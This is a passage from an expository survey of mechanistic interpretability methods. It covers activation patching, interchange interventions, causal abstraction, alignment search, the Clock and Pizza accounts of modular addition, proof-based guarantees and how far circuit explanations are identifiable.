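Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another. In one version, researchers ablate a part and then restore its original activations at only some positions in the text, to find out when the network needs them. They measure

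recovery = damage repaired / original damage

Quirke restored the activations of the most important of the five clock-time heads in Qwen. Recovery was 0.82 when Quirke restored them only while the model was reading the prompt, and 0.06 when Quirke restored them only at the answer. The head therefore contributes before the model starts to answer. An important head for arithmetic showed the reverse pattern, with a recovery of 0.02 when Quirke restored its activations only during the prompt.

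Restoring a part's original activations narrows down when the part matters, but doesn't identify what it contributes, because this brings back everything the activations contained, relevant or not.

### Swapping part of one sum for part of another

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. This can test a specific hypothesis about which algorithm the network uses, because the algorithm predicts what the answer should be after the swap.

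Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that it first calculates S = x + y, stores S at some location, and then adds z. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the answer is 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the answer is 15. If we run the hypothesized algorithm on the base input but replace S with its value from the source input, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on the base input and replace the activations at the proposed location with those from the source input. If the network also returns 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. If it still returns 6, the network did not use that location in this run. If it returns 15, the location probably contains the sum of all three numbers.

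One swap proves little, so researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

IIA = swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's / all swaps tested

An IIA of 100 percent over all possible swaps means that the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to every replacement of S. Low scores have to be compared with a baseline. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, the base and the source have the same value of S in 6.7 percent of pairs, where the swap should not change the answer. A location that the network never uses would therefore score 6.7 percent. On a yes-or-no task, the baseline is often about 50 percent.

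The relation that these swaps test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that, for every input and every permitted change,

translation of (the network's state after the change) = the algorithm's state after the translated change

Researchers usually want a version in which each variable of the algorithm also has its own separate set of units in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why this condition matters: if we know only that the two systems agree under corresponding interventions, we don't know where in the network each variable is.

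If the test succeeds, it supports a much stronger conclusion than a probe does, namely that the location contains x + y and the network combines it with z to get the answer. The test can also fail. In Geiger and colleagues' work on logical relations between sentences, BERT was right 88 percent of the time and partly matched an algorithm that works out the relation phrase by phrase. A simpler network that was right only 46 percent of the time did not match the algorithm at all.

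### When does a pattern of activations represent something?

Researchers often say that a network "represents" a property, such as the carry in a sum. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as parts of a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

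Suppose we think that certain activations represent whether the units column of a sum produces a carry. To test whether they contain this information, we train a probe to predict the carry from them. To test whether the network uses it, we remove the information about the carry while preserving everything else, such as information about the digits. If the network uses the carry, it should get worse in the way we would expect. On 27 + 34, for example, it should become unsure whether the answer is 61 or 51. If it answers 8 instead, we have probably damaged something besides the carry.

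To test for misrepresentation, we look at the network's mistakes. If the network answers 51, perhaps those activations wrongly indicate that there is no carry. We change them to indicate a carry, again leaving everything else alone, and see whether the answer becomes 61. Harding's own example is BERT judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If it did so because some of its activations wrongly indicated that "waltzes" was a verb, then changing those activations to indicate a noun should make it accept the sentence.

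*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include the last criterion, misrepresentation, because misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a failure. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria for beliefs and finds that adding misrepresentation to them would be redundant.

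What counts as an error also depends on which algorithm we say the network implements. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it drops the carry in 27 + 34. We could say that it implements ordinary addition and misrepresents the carry in this case. Or we could say that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm, "add, except that 27 + 34 is 51", and misrepresents nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that to speak of misrepresentation, we seem to have to favour some algorithms over others that fit the network better, perhaps because the favoured ones are simpler and predict more. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the related point that, in brains as well as machines, whether activity misrepresents something depends on an assumption about the task or about which formats of information are usable.

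### Learning where to make the swap

Harding's tests require changing one property and leaving the others alone, which is hard when a single neuron contributes to several properties. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, p and q, and should return "true" only if both are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

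h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is always right. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and suppose that h₁ stores p. Swapping p should give (1, 1) and the answer "true". But if we replace the base's h₁ of −0.34 with the source's 0.60, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still returns "false".

The hypothesis about p was right, but we made the swap in the wrong place. The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, one coordinate is p and the other is q. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives hidden units of 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the network returns "true".

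In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. Choose a layer, an algorithm, and how many coordinates to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Take a base and a source, rotate the activations of both, and replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
3. Undo the rotation, run the remaining layers, and compare the answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
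4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, without changing the network, and repeat for many pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates. Patching individual neurons is the special case in which the coordinates are not transformed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had an IIA of 100 percent, while the best alignment using groups of individual neurons reached 73 percent. For an algorithm that only stores the first object and makes every comparison at the end, DAS stayed near the 50 percent expected by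 chance. These scores come from the same data that DAS used to learn the rotations, so the high ones are less impressive, but the contrast between the algorithms is still informative.

Even a perfect score can mislead us about what a set of coordinates represents. In another experiment, DAS found coordinates in BERT that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second rotation then split those coordinates into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The variable for matching pairs did not split this way, which is better evidence that the small network had computed whether the objects matched.

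### Any algorithm can be matched to any network

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as

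- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- every layer's activations are different for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost;
- for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that would lead to it;
- the network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables; and
- the network gives the right answers.

Ordinary language models come close to meeting most of these conditions. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct if we ignore rounding. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

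The theorem holds because a complicated alignment can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, the alignment can recover the input, calculate any intermediate value the algorithm uses, and output that value as a coordinate. After the swap, it has to map the altered coordinates back to activations, and it can choose ones that make the network give the required answer. A network that had only memorised a table of sums, but met the theorem's conditions, could therefore be aligned equally well with an algorithm that adds column by column or one that adds the tens first. A probe that does its own addition raises the same problem, but the alignment also controls what the network does next.

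The theorem guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, so the researchers also checked whether training could find one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm uses one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse, to pick the answer. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The alignment was a small neural network with up to eight layers.

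With the most complicated alignments, the IIA was almost perfect even for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but its IIA was close to 100 percent from the start. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it does not cover these untrained models, and the problem occurs in practice even where the proof does not apply. On the task about matching pairs, complicated alignments reached over 80 percent on networks with random weights. In trained networks, rotations had given a good alignment in the first layer and a poor one in the third, but this difference disappeared with complicated alignments.

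The attempt failed for the algorithm that stores only the first object, where even complicated alignments stayed around 50 percent. The theorem implies that a perfect alignment exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the ones they tried were too small to express it.

If we allow only linear alignments, such as rotations, we may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but with no limit on the alignment, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. There is no agreed way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better score. Sutter and colleagues point out that the earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be was never settled either.

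### Why restrict alignments to linear ones?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem long before language models existed. They argued that under loose enough rules for matching physical states to steps of a program, almost any object could count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument. They concede that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some alignment matches to it, but argue that few of these algorithms explain anything. The minimal sense is that the alignment shows how to control the network as if it were running the algorithm.

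In their view, a good explanation must predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined, including after further training. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child really compares the pairs, the child should succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the network itself can feed new inputs into it. If the alignment feeds them in instead, there is no reason to expect the network to handle a new input as the algorithm predicts.

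Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. Testing on new material can therefore expose at least some alignments that fit the training cases without capturing how the network works.

This is also a reason to prefer linear alignments. A network layer starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily pick out information that lies along a direction in the activations. A rotation also has little capacity to perform the algorithm's calculation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear alignments helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. In a related task, for example, the model judges whether a price falls between two numbers, and it should not matter whether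 the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

Linear alignments also follow training more closely. In the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100 percent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear assumption, but that they can't justify the inclination formally. Linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

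Restricting alignments to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size, so no rotation can separate the two. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text. This supports using linear alignments in those models, though most researchers had looked only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear alignments when there are independent grounds for expecting a linear form, and otherwise reporting how the score changes as the alignment becomes more complicated.

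### Effects that the intervention creates

Even a linear intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Quirke and others cite a 2023 demonstration of this by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. For example, a network might have a unit D that is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but which no later layer reads. Another unit, U, could change the answer but is 0 for every ordinary input. If the base has no carry and the source has one, swapping only the component of the activations along the diagonal between D and U moves D from −1 to 0 and U from 0 to 1. The answer then changes as if we had found the carry, but only because U is no longer 0.

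Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this can happen even if both directions are active in normal use. In their example, a model correctly follows "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". One direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose another direction distinguishes "man" from "woman" but has nothing to do with the verb. An alignment that combines the two can make it look as if the model chooses "is" for men and "are" for women. They call the result a parasite feature.

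The network from the last section that adds three numbers is an arithmetic example. Its unit A contains i + j but has no effect, and its unit B contains the whole sum and determines the output. On the base input (1, 2, 3), A is 3 and B is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), A is 9 and B is 15. Suppose we make a linear, reversible change of coordinates to A and B − A. If we set A to 9 and hold B − A at its base value of 3, B becomes 12, and so does the answer. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 percent. By this test, the network adds i and j and then adds k, which it does not do.

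Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in trained language models on two tasks, agreement between words and two-digit addition, with linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations. Researchers disagree about how much such illusions matter. Wu and colleagues replied to the 2023 demonstration that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network normally ignores. That seems reasonable if the aim is to control the network, but an alignment that makes an idle unit look essential gives the wrong answer about how the network adds. Checking each direction separately can help. In the three-number network, changing A while holding B fixed shows that A is idle.

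### Does the effect carry over to another prompt?

Someone who calls a head "the addition head" usually means that its activations carry an instruction to add. If so, moving those activations into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding. Quirke tested this prediction on heads that had already passed the usual tests. Removing the heads damaged performance selectively, a probe could identify the type of problem from their activations, and in most cases restoring those activations while the model processed the prompt repaired most of the damage.

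The best example is the clock-time head in Qwen. Quirke took its activations from a prompt to add times and put them into a matching prompt to subtract, which multiplied the probability of the addition prompt's answer by about 3.4. In a control, Quirke moved activations between prompts for the same calculation, and the corresponding probability rose by a factor of about 3.8. Since the effect was no smaller when the calculation stayed the same, the head had apparently carried over the general context of the prompt, not addition in particular.

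The table shows some of the other results. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer. A successful transfer should raise this log-probability more than the controls do.

| Model and problem | Damage repaired by restoring the prompt activations | Effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
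| Mistral 7B, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, comparisons | 0.95 | Rose, but so did the controls |

None of the eight heads or sets of heads that the models needed during the prompt transferred a calculation cleanly. Quirke also looked for a direction in Qwen's activations that distinguished addition from subtraction inside longer problems, such as (a + b) × c. A probe could easily read the operation, but pushing the activations along that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts either way.

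A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a real one. Quirke showed that the method could detect one when the prompt left the task open, since adding a known "task" pattern to Qwen's activations raised its success rate from 27 to 80 percent. The same pattern had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the situation in the main experiment. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, the method overrode an explicit instruction in only one of three training runs, because the other two had not formed a compact pattern to move. The full test also covered only attention heads, and only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. The instruction to add could be elsewhere in these models, or spread over many parts.

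The results are therefore good evidence that these particular heads are not portable switches for a calculation, but weak evidence that no such switch exists. Transfers between prompts can support more modest claims. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into addition problems, the transfer often worked, but it carried over a sum that Llama 3.1 8B had already calculated, not an instruction to add.

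## Can two different explanations of one network pass the same tests?

Two different explanations can pass the same tests even when the network is tiny and the task is simple arithmetic. Evidence has identifiability if it singles out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction lacks identifiability if we put no limit on the alignment. But the problem also arises with explanations that researchers have seriously proposed. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock.

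### The Clock and the Pizza

On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained on sums of this kind places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and show that very similar networks often use a different method, which they call the Pizza.

Let w be the angle per unit, which is 30 degrees on a 12-hour clock. The Clock has three steps:

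1. Put a and b on the circle at angles wa and wb. The numbers 5 and 9 go to 150 and 270 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply them: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine. The result here is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is at the angle just found. The number at 60 degrees is 2.

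The Pizza starts from the same circle but works inside it:

1. Put a and b on the circle as before.
2. Average the two positions, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway between the centre and the edge.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint without changing its distance from the centre. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock.
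4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Doubling works because the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line between 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock, and doubling either hour gives 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3, for example, is in the direction of 1 o'clock.

Both methods produce 2 as the answer to 5 + 9. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1, but the Pizza gives it 0.5, because the first part of the Pizza's formula measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. Other sums with the same answer show the difference more clearly.

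| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are also at the centre, although these sums have different answers. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of w, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

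### Telling them apart

Finding the circle with a probe doesn't show which method a network uses, because both methods start with it. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that added numbers up to 58, wrapping round at 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, the researchers had fixed the attention so it could only average the two inputs. The Clock method requires multiplying the two inputs, which standard attention can do. Without that multiplication, a network can still easily compute absolute values, which are enough for the Pizza method.

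The researchers tested each circle by removing the others. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy dropped to zero for pairs with certain differences, as the Pizza explanation predicts. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The researchers also nudged the position of each input number and compared the effects on the output. In the Pizza, only the average of the two positions matters, so moving either number has the same effect. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard network.

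For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Someone who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75 percent as a reasonable fit with some noise, since it looks poor only in comparison with the Pizza's 99 percent.

The test is also less clear when all the circles are working. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated why the complete output of supposed Pizza networks looks more like the Clock's. They found that these networks also use circles with twice the angle per unit, which place numbers from opposite sides of the original circles close together. These extra circles handle the sums that the Pizza would otherwise miss. Zhong and colleagues had noticed them but thought they contributed little.

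The original account of the Pizza also left out how the network doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it does so by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds to midpoints on one side of the circle, centred on some direction, and pushes the output towards twice that angle. Together, the neurons approximate an integral by adding up thin rectangles under a curve:

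∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ goes once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own value of φ. In the most closely studied network, the output angles were almost exactly twice the input angles, and the pattern held in another 150 networks.

### Two accounts that were both incomplete

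Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two things in which every step can be undone. Another example is combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers have trained small networks to output that single rearrangement when given the other two.

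Two research teams explained these networks differently. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron sorts rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and helps rule out answers in the wrong class.

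Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks on the same task and found both teams' patterns in every one. Each neuron's weights were built from the entries of one type of matrix and also stayed the same within certain classes of rearrangements. But neither account explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

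The missing structure is easiest to picture with four objects. The network learns the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement of the objects rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five objects, the simplest version has five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart. Each neuron handles one pair of corners, which can be the same corner twice.

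To score a possible answer, the network in effect undoes the first rearrangement, applies the possible answer and undoes the second. It subtracts a penalty from the score for each corner that then lines up with a different corner. The right answer leaves every corner where it started, so it gets no penalty and tends to score highest.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that the common type needs only 5 points, while the rare type needs at least 10. With one neuron for each pair of points, the common type needs 25 neurons and the rare type at least 100.

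Stander and colleagues had tested their account with a series of interventions, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account could not describe, and the results were again consistent with the account. At least in this case, passing these tests was only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

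### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had developed. The idea is that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The version that Wu and colleagues used has four steps:

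1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that this lead could shrink in the real network.
4. Count the input as proved if the lead is larger than the possible shrinkage.

The share of inputs proved in this way is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. Suppose an idealised adder gives the correct answer, 57, a score of 10 and its nearest rival a score of 7. If that lead can shrink by at most 2 in the real network, the network must also answer 57. If the lead could shrink by 4, the sum doesn't count as proved, even if the network gets it right.

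A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The less accurate an explanation is, the more its idealised network differs from the real one, so the lead could shrink more and the guaranteed accuracy is lower. A more complete explanation can reduce the computation needed. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, for example, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so running the idealised network once is enough to find it.

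Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the number that gets the most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which relied on this explanation to different degrees. The table shows the average results for three of them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
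|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof works because a network of this kind that is right on the simpler sequences must also be right on the others. The third doesn't check even the simpler sequences one by one, but it must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. One of its calculations relies on knowing which parts of the network hardly vary, and without it the guarantee fell to 34.9 percent for about the same amount of computation. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, which is further evidence that the guarantee reflects how well the explanation fits.

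For the rearrangement networks, Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. The researchers investigated these failures and found that many of the networks did not fully match the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks without such mismatches, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 percent.

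The account based on classes guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because whoever turns an informal explanation into a proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge they may have done. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, although it doesn't rule out a second explanation that would support an equally good proof.

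### Why the proofs have stayed with small networks

The networks in these 2024 studies had only one layer, and the main obstacle to going further is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation gets 100 numbers inside a network slightly wrong, each by 0.1. If the errors are random, most cancel out and the total is typically around 1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which makes the total 10. Later calculations can then multiply the error.

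Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. When they simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For a better guarantee, they would have needed to know why the errors cancel, and they suspect that often there is no short explanation. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

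Their networks also lacked the layers of neurons that make up much of an ordinary transformer. Yip and colleagues took a step towards including these by using the integral to bound the error of the Pizza's doubling step without trying every pair of numbers, but they still studied a one-layer network that only did modular addition.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

For larger networks, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to be responsible for one behaviour. They call a circuit faithful if it still produces the behaviour when they remove the other components or replace those components' activations with activations from other inputs. But several circuits in the same network may pass this test.

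In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the same tests, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, XOR is modular addition that wraps round at 2, so 1 + 1 is 0. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

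"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations in terms of simple logical operations. A single unit can have more than one interpretation because its activation is a number, and the researcher has to choose a cut-off between "false" and "true". If a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, about 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are, then a cut-off of 0.25 makes it an "or" and a cut-off of 0.75 makes it an "and".

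Different explanations can also pass the same tests when researchers start from an algorithm instead of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, as we would expect if the network had less spare capacity, but only up to about four operations. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

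These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately. But the two algorithms for XOR use different intermediate steps, and both passed the interchange test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

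### Early layers or late layers?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use a program that finds one, and they have to choose its settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much these settings matter. Mahale had in mind the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Such documentation would be of little use if two competent analysts could study the same model and file contradictory statements.

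The August 2026 study used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences in which it has to work out which of two people received something. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to put in place of removed activations and how to measure a circuit's success. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread.

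The most common statement, drawn from 41 percent of the circuits, was that early layers produce the behaviour, with the work spread over many components. The next most common, drawn from 28 percent, was that late layers produce it, using only a few components. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different statements 73 percent of the time, and the typical pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

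Much of this comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. Mahale's counts imply that almost 90 percent of the circuits behind the "early layers" statement had at least 5,000 connections, out of about 32,000 in the model. A third of all the circuits had just ten connections, and circuits that small got only about half the examples right. It isn't surprising that circuits that barely do the task point to different layers from circuits that contain a large part of the model.

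Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of the same size, and ignored size in the statements. The disagreement fell to 27 percent. This is a fairer measure of how much the analyst's choices matter, and it is still too high for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer. No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the most influential choice, the measure of success, would only have reduced the original 73 percent to 59 percent. However, circuits of the same size disagreed less than random sets of connections did, so the method does find something. The study covers one small model and one task.

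### Is it a circuit for addition?

A circuit can also be important to a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. They identified the most important components for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples.

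The more established of the two methods for finding circuits found mostly the same components from one example to the next. Removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition more than removing a random set of similar components did, so the circuit passed the usual test of importance. But across the six tasks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same big blocks of neurons, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

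Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. They were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4 percent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples.

The choice of method also affected which components were found more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. If someone reports the components of "the addition circuit", we may therefore learn more about the method than about addition.

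### Different circuits, same mechanism

But different circuits can still give the same explanation. If a network has several routes for the same information, a program that removes unnecessary connections may keep different routes on different runs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this accounts for much of the variation between circuits.

The researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a simple copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the start of the same series again, and has to continue it. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. The researchers searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

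The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this may not mean that the model copies rare words in a different way. In the largest model, adding the connections found only for one frequency band to a shared core raised accuracy on that band by 76 points and on the others by 73, so those connections were evidently useful for copying in general. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for almost all of the circuits' performance. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another in the same four models, the answer changed to match the first prompt at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts used words from the same band.

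To check that these tests did not always give the same result, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. The first token indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations showed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect a real difference.

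Mahale replies that the circuits in GPT-2 were not interchangeable in this way. Any two were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, which is almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. Chance agreement also weakens one piece of evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues, that their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. Two circuits that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The experiments with added connections and copied activations are better evidence.

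The two studies do not really conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the settings the same and changed the words, and in all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the settings, and many of the resulting circuits could barely do the task. Circuits that perform well probably share a mechanism in many cases, but a list of connections is not enough to show it.

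The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look more faithful than it is. Many studies keep every connection leaving a selected component, including connections outside the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of one small set of shared connections by 85 percentage points over keeping only that set.

### Is there one algorithm after all?

The Clock and the Pizza may be versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

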